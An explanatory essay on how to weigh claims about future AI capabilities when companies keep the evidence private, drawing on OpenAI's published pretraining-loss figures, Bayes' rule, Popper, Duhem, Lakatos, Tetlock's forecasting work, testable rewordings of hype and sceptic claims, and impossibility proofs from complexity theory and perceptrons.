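# Judging claims about future AI capabilities when the evidence is private

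## What is claimed about future AI, and who holds the evidence

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) make strong claims about what their systems will soon do, and critics make equally strong claims about what such systems will never do. Outsiders can only partly check these claims because much of the relevant evidence is proprietary, meaning that a company holds data, models or test results that outsiders cannot inspect. Investors, governments and ordinary readers still have to decide how much to believe.

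A case from November 2026 illustrates most of the difficulty. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that a burst of advances in pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, was conceivable as soon as 2027. He compared this with what had happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been trying its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year, and once pretraining had improved to a certain point, solutions began appearing one after another in staff chat threads, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay.

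Readers could not see what had led Pachocki to that date. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, readers had one score for each of 13 OpenAI models. Each score measured how well the model predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the company had never published such scores before. OpenAI chose the measure, the sample and when to release the scores. It did not disclose the computing power used for each model, which Raschka (2026) regretted in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, though he praised the release.

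### Some vocabulary

A large language model is a program with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, developers run large amounts of text through the model and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better. Raschka uses the example "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that word after the first three. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.30. The pretraining loss is the average over all tokens in the test text. OpenAI published this figure, which is also reported as log-perplexity.

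Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. Developers give the model tasks, often ones a computer can mark, and reward successful outputs. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what the model gains at this stage, which can be a lot. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

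Capability scores generally come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. A score also depends on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, extra training and computing time the tester uses to bring out what the model can do. Two honest testers can therefore get different scores from the same model.

Developers improve models by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters, and by algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that achieve the same performance with less computing power or better performance with the same amount. The two are hard to separate. In the September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", because progress on methods tends to go with access to computing power.

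Outsiders can study some of this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one publicly known training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on the combinations. At the largest amount of computation they tested, better data had made training about 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model recipes had made it about 3.7 times more efficient. That amount was 10^19 arithmetic operations, which is tiny by the standards of a leading company. The largest models are trained on private data with private recipes, so only their developers can measure whether the same split holds for them.

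### Four kinds of claim

Some claims that sound like forecasts are about the present, so the evidence already exists and outsiders lack only access to it. The last point on OpenAI's chart belongs to an unreleased internal model, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in the mostly friendly *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), noticed a further gap between it and the best model on sale. To confirm a claim about what an unreleased model can do now, somebody needs the model, or at least its outputs and the test, and OpenAI holds all of these. It also holds the records behind a related figure that Huxiu passes on. In March 2026, OpenAI's AI agents completed without help 23% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 46%. An outsider would want to know who picked the tasks, who estimated the hours and what counted as completion.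 OpenAI also published some less flattering detail, and Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks on which agents spent four to eight hours had still needed a person to step in at least once.

Other claims hold that a measured trend will continue. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki reported a strong expectation, "based on internal results", that the recent speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. The word "could" makes this expectation awkward to test, but its general meaning is clear. Since future measurements don't exist yet, supporting such a claim takes past measurements, an account of what drove them, and some reason to think the drivers will last. Outsiders have a fair number of past measurements. The research group Epoch AI fitted several candidate curves to four measures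 of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data held back from the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. But companies know far more than anyone else about the drivers, such as their own spending on computing power, their data and their changes of method.

Other claims assert that a workable scale or method exists and that somebody will find it, without saying what it is. Philosophers call these existential claims. The predicted burst of pretraining advances in 2027 is one, because Pachocki could not list advances that nobody had yet made. A looser example is from the launch of GPT-5.5, an earlier model from the company, when Pachocki told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Finding a working method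 would prove such a claim. Until then, the best evidence is early results from small experiments and the record of how often similar research succeeds.

When an AI company says "we expect breakthroughs," it may already have the method. It may also be expressing a hope, and perhaps nobody, including the company, holds decisive evidence. The wording may be the same in both cases, so outsiders may be unable to tell them apart from the statement alone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses how algorithmic progress could accumulate unused inside AI companies if they agreed to limit their training runs.

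Sceptics make a corresponding claim, that an approach can never reach a goal. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system able to do any intellectual task a person can do. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) lists Landgrebe and Smith (2019) and Fjelland (2020) among the writers on the controversy over whether AGI is technically feasible. Failures by today's models cannot establish that an approach will never work, because the claim covers every future scale, data set and variation on the approach. Establishing it would take an impossibility result, a proof that no member of a precisely defined class of methods can reach a precisely defined goal. Anyone could check such a proof without a company's cooperation. A single success in a laboratory would refute the claim, but that success might be kept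 private, and the sceptic might not hear of it for a year.

People easily confuse these claims. OpenAI's 13 numbers are evidence about how fast pretraining has improved. They are much weaker evidence that researchers or AI systems will find a particular number of new methods by a particular year, but a reader impressed by the curve can miss the difference. Critics make the same mistake when they show that a current model fails at some task and conclude that its whole family always will.

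### Hype

Hype is a claim stated more strongly than the available evidence supports, whether or not the claim is true. For an outside reader, the available evidence is only what has been made public. An insider with good unpublished results can therefore make a statement that is well supported within the company but is hype to everyone else. If the results were published, the same statement would no longer be hype.

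The wording of a claim can become stronger as it is repeated, and the change is easy to miss. Pachocki's essay treated a burst of advances by 2027 as conceivable. In a Bloomberg story, which Deccan Chronicle ran as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), Pachocki "warned" that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. Huxiu's headline opened, in translation, with the claim that humanity does not have much time left. All three versions rested on the same essay and chart. Calling the 2027 claim hype is not much use without specifying whose version is meant.

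Hyped claims can turn out true. If someone had predicted in 2022, when GPT-3.5 was new, that a language model would help prove the Riemann hypothesis within four years, the prediction would have been hype, because no public evidence came close to supporting it. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had gone unproved for more than 150 years. But on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof made with the company's model Claude, along with about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code.

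Modest claims can also turn out to be false. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, but Mowshowitz observes that they differed little in pretraining. At the end of 2025, a forecaster inside OpenAI with full access to the pretraining figures could have predicted more of the same, and that forecast would have been cautious and well supported. But Cotra and colleagues estimate that the company's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it was before, so the forecast would have been wrong even though it drew on private data.

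Scholars who study hype usually mean more by the word. Belsunces Gonçalves describes hype as exaggerated talk about the future that people use deliberately to win money, attention and political support. The paper adds the idea of "deep hype", whose promises are so vague and so far in the future that nobody can verify them now. It also makes an observation that is useful for judging individual claims. A technology with broad, ill-defined uses can survive disappointment because its promoters can change what they promise, whereas if a narrowly defined one such as insulin doesn't work, the failure is visible. The paper grants that hype sometimes leads to breakthroughs, though often it does not.

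This theoretical paper works from statements by prominent people in the field. It doesn't count how many such promises failed, so readers can't use it to estimate how likely the next one is to fail. Its definition also fits only people who promise too much, whereas the plainer definition includes critics who say "never" because a chatbot gave a few bad answers. Whatever their motive, these critics have also claimed more than the evidence supports.

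### How far evidence should move a belief

Probability theory has a standard answer to the question of how much a new piece of evidence should change one's mind. It is Bayes' rule, and its most convenient form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before new evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

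Suppose one house in ten on a street has a leaking pipe under the floor, so the prior odds of a leak in any given house are 1 to 9. A damp meter reads high in 80% of the houses with a leak and in 20% of those without, so a high reading has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31%. A leak is still unlikely after a high reading, even though the meter is right 80% of the time, because leaks are rare. If a meter reads high in every house, its likelihood ratio is 1 and a high reading should not change the odds.

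The denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is false, is usually the harder part to estimate for claims about AI. Readers can easily imagine what a company would announce if its next model were a great advance. To estimate what it would announce if the model were a mild disappointment, they need to know something about its habits, its incentives and the results it did not publish. Readers also start from different priors, so two careful people can agree on the likelihood ratio for OpenAI's chart and still disagree about AI in 2027.

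### Why companies keep evidence private

Companies admit to competition more readily than to any other reason for secrecy. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Companies keep training recipes, data and computing budgets secret for the same reason. This secrecy can hide weakness as well as strength, since a company that is behind has as much reason to conceal its position as one that is ahead.

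When the real motive for secrecy is security, the hidden material may well be more impressive than the public material, because the more powerful a method is, the stronger the reason to keep it quiet. Larsen and colleagues worry that unused algorithmic progress could leak or be stolen, speeding up other developers. Companies have similar reasons to withhold details of dangerous abilities and of weaknesses in their own defences.

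Legal reasons for withholding evidence include contracts with customers and suppliers, users' privacy, lawsuits over training data, and rules on what a company may tell investors. These can keep a lot of evidence private, but a document that a lawyer withholds over a privacy clause could contain anything, so its absence is poor evidence about how capable the models are.

A company that wants to avoid embarrassment hides failed training runs, poor scores and incidents that contradict its public image. This selective disclosure means that outsiders don't see a fair sample of its results. Where this motive dominates, the hidden evidence is on average worse than the published evidence. Few companies will admit to this motive, and they may give one of the other reasons for secrecy instead.

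A single decision can also have several reasons. OpenAI has hidden its reasoning models' chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers, since it released the first such model. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says the main purpose is safety, because if users never see the working, the company is under less pressure to train the model to make it look good, and researchers can keep using it to spot bad behaviour. A secondary purpose was to stop rivals from training their own models on it.

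Outsiders can only guess what a company's silence means when they don't know the reason for it. When OpenAI released its figures, Nathan Calvin wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that he strongly suspected METR's report on Anthropic had contained equivalent scores in the passages removed before publication. Calvin said he had no inside information, but it seemed natural to him that METR would have looked at such scores. Lorica notes that Anthropic shared measurements of the same kind within about two weeks. So the company did have such figures, but outsiders still don't know whether METR's unredacted report contained them.

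## Why promises of more scale or better algorithms are hard to refute

In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed distinguishing scientific claims from other kinds by whether they are falsifiable. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would rule it out. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would refute it. Seeing only white swans, however many, doesn't prove the claim, since the next one may be black.

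Popper pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that claims of existence, conversely, can be proved by observation but not refuted by it. One white raven would prove that white ravens exist, but no search could refute the claim, because it specifies no place or time. A white raven may be living somewhere nobody has searched, or may hatch next century. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point about unicorns, since failing to see one here doesn't establish that nobody could see one elsewhere.

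Popper classed bare existence claims as unscientific, though not necessarily false. He also discussed an awkward case from chemistry, in which the periodic table implied that an element with atomic number 72 existed. As Popper told the story, every search for it failed until the physicist Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to work out several of the element's properties. Chemists then knew what to look for, and they found hafnium. The bare claim had given them nothing to test, whereas Bohr's theory predicted properties they could check, and finding different ones would have counted against it.

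### Two searches with no end

Promises about scaling often have the same form as the claim about white ravens. Written out in full, such a promise is:

There is an amount of computing power C such that a model trained by this method with C can do X.

Suppose someone claims that a model trained with enough computation could run a company without help. A laboratory trains a model with 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the model can't do it. If ability never falls as scale rises, this failure also rules out every smaller amount, but 10^27 or 10^30 operations might still be enough. Each tenfold increase costs far more than the last, so the laboratory will run out of money with larger amounts still untested.

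A promise of better algorithms adds another search:

There is a method A and an amount of computing power C such that a model trained by A with C can do X.

A failure with one amount of computing power can rule out all smaller amounts, but methods have no such order, and a small change to a training program can turn a failure into a success. There are about 10^301 (2^1000) possible programs of 1,000 bits, which is the length of about 125 characters of text. Nearly all of them are useless, but nobody has a list of the ones that aren't. Each method would also have to be tested at different scales, because one that failed in a small experiment might work in a larger one. Researchers therefore can't rule out even a single method by experiment alone.

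For many abilities, the claim that some system could have them is probably true but not very useful. A human brain is a physical system that can run a company, so we know such a system is possible. Investors and governments want to know whether a particular company will soon find a workable method that it can afford.

The claim that "scaling works" is also hard to refute because it has several meanings. It may mean that pretraining loss keeps falling along the expected curve as computing power grows, that models with lower loss are also better at useful tasks, or that the improvement is large enough to repay the cost. A defender who loses the argument about cost can fall back on the claim that loss is still falling as expected. Critics who say scaling has "hit a wall" can switch meanings in the same way, and often don't specify which one they intend.

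### What a failed prediction refutes

Suppose a company makes the definite prediction that its next model, trained with ten times the computing power, will pass a certain medical exam by June. If the model fails the exam in June, it is still unclear what the failure has refuted.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem raised this difficulty in the early twentieth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out his argument. A hypothesis implies nothing observable by itself. Scientists derive a prediction from it only by adding other assumptions, such as how their instruments work:

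(H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies P

Here H is the hypothesis, the As are the added assumptions and P is the prediction. If P is false, at least one item inside the brackets is false, but we can't tell which from logic alone. Duhem's example was an experiment on light by Léon Foucault. Newton's followers held that light consists of particles, and their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault's experiment indicated the reverse. Duhem argued that this result refuted the particle theory's assumptions only as a set, and that physicists could have kept the particles and changed another assumption.

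The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all knowledge. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but goes there and sees none, can decide that they are on a different street or, in desperation, that they are hallucinating. Quine didn't think these reactions were sensible, but he argued that a person who is attached enough to a belief can always keep it by giving up others. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

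The company with the failed exam can keep its claim by giving up one of many other assumptions. Perhaps the training data were poor, a hardware fault or software bug spoiled the run, or the elicitation was weak. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology. It says that readers of a developer's report may be unable to tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits, weak elicitation or safeguards that held the model back.

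A developer can investigate why a model fell short, because it has the training logs and can repeat the test, but outsiders usually get only the explanation. In late 2024, news outlets reported that new base models (models fresh from pretraining) at several leading companies had improved less than hoped. One popular explanation was a shortage of good text, which outsiders could not check. METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 suggests that whatever had gone wrong there was not permanent. But outsiders can't explain this improvement either. They can't tell how much came from scale and how much from better data or methods, because OpenAI didn't disclose how much computing power each model used.

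A failed test is weaker evidence against H when other faulty assumptions could explain the failure. Suppose an observer gives H a probability of 50%. If H is true, the model passes only if four other assumptions also hold, each with an independent 90% chance. The model then passes with probability 0.9^4, or about 66%, and fails with probability 34%. If H is false, it certainly fails. The likelihood ratio for a failure is therefore 0.34, and a failure lowers the probability of H from 50% to 26%. If each assumption has only a 60% chance of holding, the model would probably fail even if H were true, so a failure lowers the probability only to 47%. A company can make a failure much more informative by checking its data and elicitation before the exam, which may give it a reason not to check them.

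### Repairs that predict and repairs that protect

Blaming an assumption rather than the theory is sometimes right. When Uranus departed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers tried the same approach when Mercury's orbit didn't match the theory either, and proposed a planet called Vulcan close to the sun. But Vulcan doesn't exist, and Mercury's orbit remained a puzzle until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

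The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that Popper had underestimated how stubborn good scientists are, and that they were often right to be stubborn. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) describes a research programme as having a "hard core" of basic ideas and a "protective belt" of lesser assumptions, which scientists adjust when something goes wrong. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation were a hard core, and the number of planets was part of the belt. A programme is progressive if it leads scientists to new and surprising facts, and degenerating if they only invent explanations for facts they already have. Newton's programme was progressive. Edmond Halley, for example, used it to predict when and where a comet would return, and the comet did so after both men were dead. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, whose followers had predicted that the first socialist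 revolution would come in the most industrialised society and came up with an explanation after it happened in Russia instead.

Lakatos held that a research programme earns no credit for predicting what its rivals or common opinion already expect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*. By that standard, an AI developer's prediction that its next model will score higher than its last counts for almost nothing, since practically everyone expects it.

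Suppose a laboratory blames a disappointing model on duplicated text in its training data. If it then predicts that the same model trained on cleaned data will reach a particular loss, and the model does, readers have some reason to trust the explanation. A laboratory that says only that "the data were poor" is just protecting the claim from the disappointing result.

The turn to reinforcement learning is harder to judge. OpenAI's o3 scored well above GPT-4o although the two had roughly the same pretraining loss, so the computing power used after pretraining clearly helped. People who predicted this because they expected more computing power to keep improving models in one form or another could fairly claim a success for that view. Those who had promised that pretraining alone would be enough might also say now that they had always believed in scaling, but this result doesn't support what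 they promised.

A practical weakness of Lakatos's test is that it doesn't say when to give up on a research programme. He wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes because they may need decades to become productive, and he accepted that a degenerating programme can recover. A promoter of almost any AI method could ask for the same patience. But Lakatos also thought that honesty required people to keep the record public, which AI companies often fail to do. If a company's predictions and failed runs stay private, outsiders can't tell whether an explanation came before or after the result. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish which results would have overturned their conclusions, and to state whether they registered these conditions in advance.

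### "Right, but early"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent much of his career scoring experts' political forecasts. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on the context, so a forecaster who uses the phrase can hardly be wrong. Pachocki's statements that a burst of advances is conceivable by 2027 and that recent progress "could" continue are hard to refute for the same reason.

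When a forecast is worded firmly enough to be proved wrong, forecasters can still defend it by arguing that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually and they were only wrong about the date. In AI, the second defence usually takes the form "right, but early". Pachocki doesn't need it because he promised improvements "in the medium term", which has no end date.

People apply these defences unevenly. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) studied professional observers of world politics. They tended to reject the idea that history had nearly gone differently when it threatened their favoured account of the past, but readily excused their own failed forecasts as near misses. Both habits were strongest in people with a marked preference for simple, settled answers. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's later book,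 Collins notes that experts often called their own failed predictions near misses, but almost none of them made this allowance for anyone else.

If a system achieves something in 2027, a forecaster who said 2025 did better than one who said 2060, and any sensible scoring should reflect that. The problem is letting forecasters move the date without a penalty. Probability theory gives a way to work out how large the penalty should be.

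### How an irrefutable claim loses probability

Failed searches never refute an existence statement, but by Bayes' rule they do make it less likely, provided that success would have been more likely if the statement were true. Popper would not have accepted this reasoning because, as Lakatos recounts, he argued that every theory has a probability of zero whatever the evidence. But people who have to make decisions about AI generally do assign probabilities, so they can use Bayes' rule in this way.

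Suppose an observer gives a 50% probability to the claim that some approach works. If it does work, success arrives at a constant rate r of 20% a year. This means that in any short interval the chance of success is 0.2 times the length of the interval in years, which comes to about 18% over a full year. The chance of seeing no success in t years is then e^(−rt). If the approach doesn't work, the chance of seeing no success is 1. For a prior probability p, Bayes' rule gives:

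probability that it works, after t years without success = p·e^(−rt) / (p·e^(−rt) + 1 − p)

At a rate of 20% a year, e^(−rt) is e^(−1), or about 0.37, after five years. The probability that the approach works falls from 50% to 0.37/1.37, or about 27%. At a rate of 2% a year, e^(−rt) is about 0.90 after five years, and the probability is only slightly below 50%.

| Years without success | If success arrives at 20% a year | If success arrives at 2% a year |
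|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 27% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 12% | 45% |
| 20 | 2% | 40% |
| 50 | under 0.01% | 27% |

Someone who expects success at a rate of 2% a year has to wait 50 years to lose as much confidence as someone who expects 20% loses in five. Vague timing therefore protects a claim, because a company that never commits to a rate can imply 20% when it is raising money and 2% when it has no results to show.

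The same calculation also helps assess the claim of being "right, but early". Suppose a believer is unsure which rate is correct and starts by giving each an even chance. After five years without success, the probability of the slow rate has risen to 71%, so the believer is right to push the expected date back. But the probability that the approach works at all should also have fallen from 50% to 39%, and the chance of success within the next five years from 18% to about 10%. A believer who moves the date back but is as confident about the next five years as they were about the first five hasn't taken the failure into account.

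The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of this model. AI companies spend far more each year than the year before, so if success depends on effort, a failure in 2026 should be stronger evidence against an approach than one in 2016. If an approach works only above some minimum scale, failures below that scale are very weak evidence against it. Promoters should state that scale in advance, because anyone can invent one after a failure.

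Secrecy also weakens the evidence. The figures in the table are correct only if the observer would hear of a success. If half of all successes stayed secret throughout the first five years, the probability in the 20% column would fall only to 41%.

### Sceptics and the shrinking X

The claim "Language models will never do X" covers every future model, so a single model that does X refutes it. Sceptics who make this claim therefore take a greater risk of being proved wrong than the optimists do. In practice, though, they can avoid refutation by changing what X means.

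Lakatos described this manoeuvre in *Proofs and Refutations*, an imaginary classroom discussion of a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The conjecture is that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, always equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a mitred picture frame has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. One response is to restrict the conjecture to "normal" polyhedra, meaning those without holes, which rescues it but makes it cover less. Someone who keeps adding such restrictions will end up claiming only that the formula holds for the polyhedra for which it holds.

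Claims about what AI can't do can also be made impossible to refute. Suppose a critic says that models will never reason. A model then solves problems that everyone had thought required reasoning, and the critic says that this was pattern matching and that real reasoning is something else. If "real reasoning" comes to mean whatever models can't yet do, the claim is true by definition and can be ignored.

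But sometimes the definition really was bad. A test meant to measure reasoning may turn out to reward memory because its questions were in the training data, and then the critic is right to reject it. Lakatos's distinction also applies here. A critic who calls the test flawed, offers a better one, and predicts that models will fail it for the next three years has made a new claim that could prove wrong.

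The argument over the ARC-AGI puzzles shows how hard such cases can be to judge. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced these visual puzzles in 2019 to test the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Most people find them easy, but AI models did very poorly on them for years. By early 2025 models had come close to solving the original set, and a harder version followed in March. Some observers accused Chollet of moving the goalposts. His defenders replied that he had only ever meant the puzzles as a step toward general intelligence, and that a perfect score would not show that a system had it. They could disagree because they remembered his earlier statements differently. Chollet might have prevented most of the argument by stating in 2019 what a score of 90% would and would not establish.

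### Wording that can turn out wrong

A claim about future AI becomes testable when its author fixes a date, a measure, a threshold and a limit on resources. The date and threshold prevent the author from defending a failed prediction as merely early or almost right. A fixed measure prevents either side from redefining the goal. The resource limit matters most for claims about scaling, because without one the author can always say that a larger model would succeed.

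Take the optimistic claim that a burst of advances in pretraining will come by 2027. A testable version might be:

By 31 December 2027, OpenAI will train a model that matches the pretraining loss of its best model of 1 January 2027, on the same sample of code, using at most a tenth of the computing power.

A tenfold gain in a year would be a burst by most standards. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data and better recipes together made training about 44 times more efficient over six years, if the two gains multiply, which is a little under twofold a year. Pachocki made no promise of this kind, so a failure to achieve it would not show that he was wrong. He or anyone else could add a probability, which forecasters could then grade with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower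 is better. If no such model appears, a forecast of 70% scores 0.49 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04. But OpenAI holds both the loss figures and the computing budgets, so unless an outside auditor sees them, the company would be scoring its own forecast.

For the sceptical side, take "language models can't really learn anything new". A testable version might be:

Before 2029, no system built around a language model will learn ten unpublished board games from their written rules and 20 practice matches each, then win at least half its matches against people with the same preparation, for less than $1,000 of computing per game.

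The games have to be unpublished so that nobody can train a model on them beforehand. The two sides should also agree in advance on who will choose the prompts and tools, and how long they will have, because if the model fails, an optimist will first blame weak elicitation. Both rewritten claims are much narrower than the originals. A sceptic could still say that a system that won at board games might be unable to learn a job. But the sceptic's prediction would have been publicly wrong, and readers could take that into account the next time the sceptic makes one.

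Tetlock and colleagues recommend that opposing camps make "reputational bets", in which each side agrees beforehand how much a given result should change its confidence. Some people in AI have also bet money. In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of a new film to writing a Pulitzer-worthy book and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. On the money alone, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of winning.

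The deadline is still a year away. The date and the threshold are clear, but several of the measures are not. Someone will have to decide whether a book is good enough for a Pulitzer, and the most ambitious tasks require AI to work with little or no human involvement. Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a discovery of the first rank. Marcus and Brundage could agree on every fact about how the two worked together and still disagree about how much Alpöge was involved.

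## Why it is hard to prove that an approach cannot work

A sceptic who says that an approach will never work needs a proof that it cannot work, because failed experiments are not enough. Such a proof would cover even systems that nobody has built yet or that a company keeps private.

An old example comes from geometry. For about two thousand years people looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. The rules allow only a few kinds of step, and no sequence of those steps, however long, will trisect an angle of 60 degrees. But anyone can trisect an angle by putting two marks on the straightedge and using a method usually credited to Archimedes. This doesn't contradict Wantzel's proof, which covers only unmarked straightedges.

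To prove that an approach to AI can't work, a sceptic needs formal definitions of the approach and the goal. They then have to prove that no system that fits the first definition, even one nobody has thought of yet, can reach the goal. Finally, they have to argue that the systems people build fit that definition, and that the formal goal matches what people want from them. Most disputes about impossibility in AI are about this last step, which isn't mathematical.

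The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) includes a table showing which of the field's claimed limits have proofs. The entry on the unpredictability of superhuman AI includes a query about what "superhuman" means, and the entry on AI that nobody can interrupt includes a note that the result holds only under limited assumptions. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke. A sceptic may argue that no computer could do the task, that the task would take far too long, that no system could learn it from data, or that the network can't represent the solution. Some sceptics argue instead that it is a category error to credit a language model with understanding, which may be right but is hard to turn into a theorem.

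### Two barriers around P versus NP

Computer scientists have had more success in proving limits on their own methods of proof. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, it is easy to check that an exam timetable has no clashes for any student, but finding such a timetable may mean searching through an enormous number of possible timetables. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

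In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that a large family of techniques could never settle whether P equals NP. They used oracles, imaginary devices that answer a certain kind of question in one step. Many proofs about computers still work if every computer in them gets the same oracle, usually because the proof only simulates one computer on another and doesn't depend on how it calculates. Such proofs "relativize". Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different, so no proof that relativizes can settle the question.

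The oracle that separates P and NP holds a secret list of strings of 0s and 1s, and the problem is to decide whether the list includes any string of length n. A computer given a proposed string can check it with one query, but without a hint it may have to query nearly all 2^n strings. A relativizing proof that P and NP are different would also work with the oracle that makes them equal, where its conclusion is false, so no such proof exists. In the same way, the oracle that separates them rules out a relativizing proof that they are equal.

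Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier in 1994. Researchers had hoped to show that some NP problem needs very large circuits (networks of simple logic gates). They planned to find a property that no function with small circuits has, then show that the NP problem has it. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof "natural" if the property is common among random functions and fairly quick to test for. Cryptographers believe that small circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. A natural property would provide such a test, since many random functions have it and no pseudorandom function does. So if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs very large circuits.

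These barriers don't settle P versus NP, and they don't rule out other techniques. A proof might use a property that is rare or very hard to test for. It might also use the details of how the computation works. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved a major theorem about interactive proofs by turning logical formulas into polynomials, and that theorem fails for some oracles. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique wouldn't settle P versus NP by itself either.

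The barriers are useful because an expert can fairly easily tell whether one applies to a proposed proof, by checking whether each step would still hold if an oracle were added. It is usually much harder to tell whether an AI system belongs to the class that a theorem covers.

### Perceptrons

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, was an early learning machine for recognising patterns. It has a set of detectors, each of which looks at part of an image X and outputs 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold:

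a₁φ₁(X) + a₂φ₂(X) + … + aₙφₙ(X) > θ

The φs are the detectors, the as are the weights and θ is the threshold. Training changes the weights but not the detectors.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert set out to find what perceptrons can't do. They first had to restrict the detectors, because a detector that could compute any function of the whole image could solve any such problem by itself. Under one restriction, each detector sees only the points inside a small circle. They proved that no perceptron of this kind can tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece.

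The proof needs only four figures. Each has three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short vertical link at each end. Each link joins the middle bar to either the top or bottom bar. If both links go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is separate. If one goes up and the other down, the figure is connected. The bars are so long that no detector can cover both ends.

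When both links are up, the figure is disconnected, so the total must not exceed the threshold. Suppose, for example, that it falls short by 1. Moving either link down by itself connects the figure, so each of these moves must add more than 1 to the total. If both links move down, the detectors at each end register the same changes as before, so the total rises by more than 2 and passes the threshold. The perceptron then classifies the figure as connected, although it is disconnected. No training could help, because the proof covers every choice of weights.

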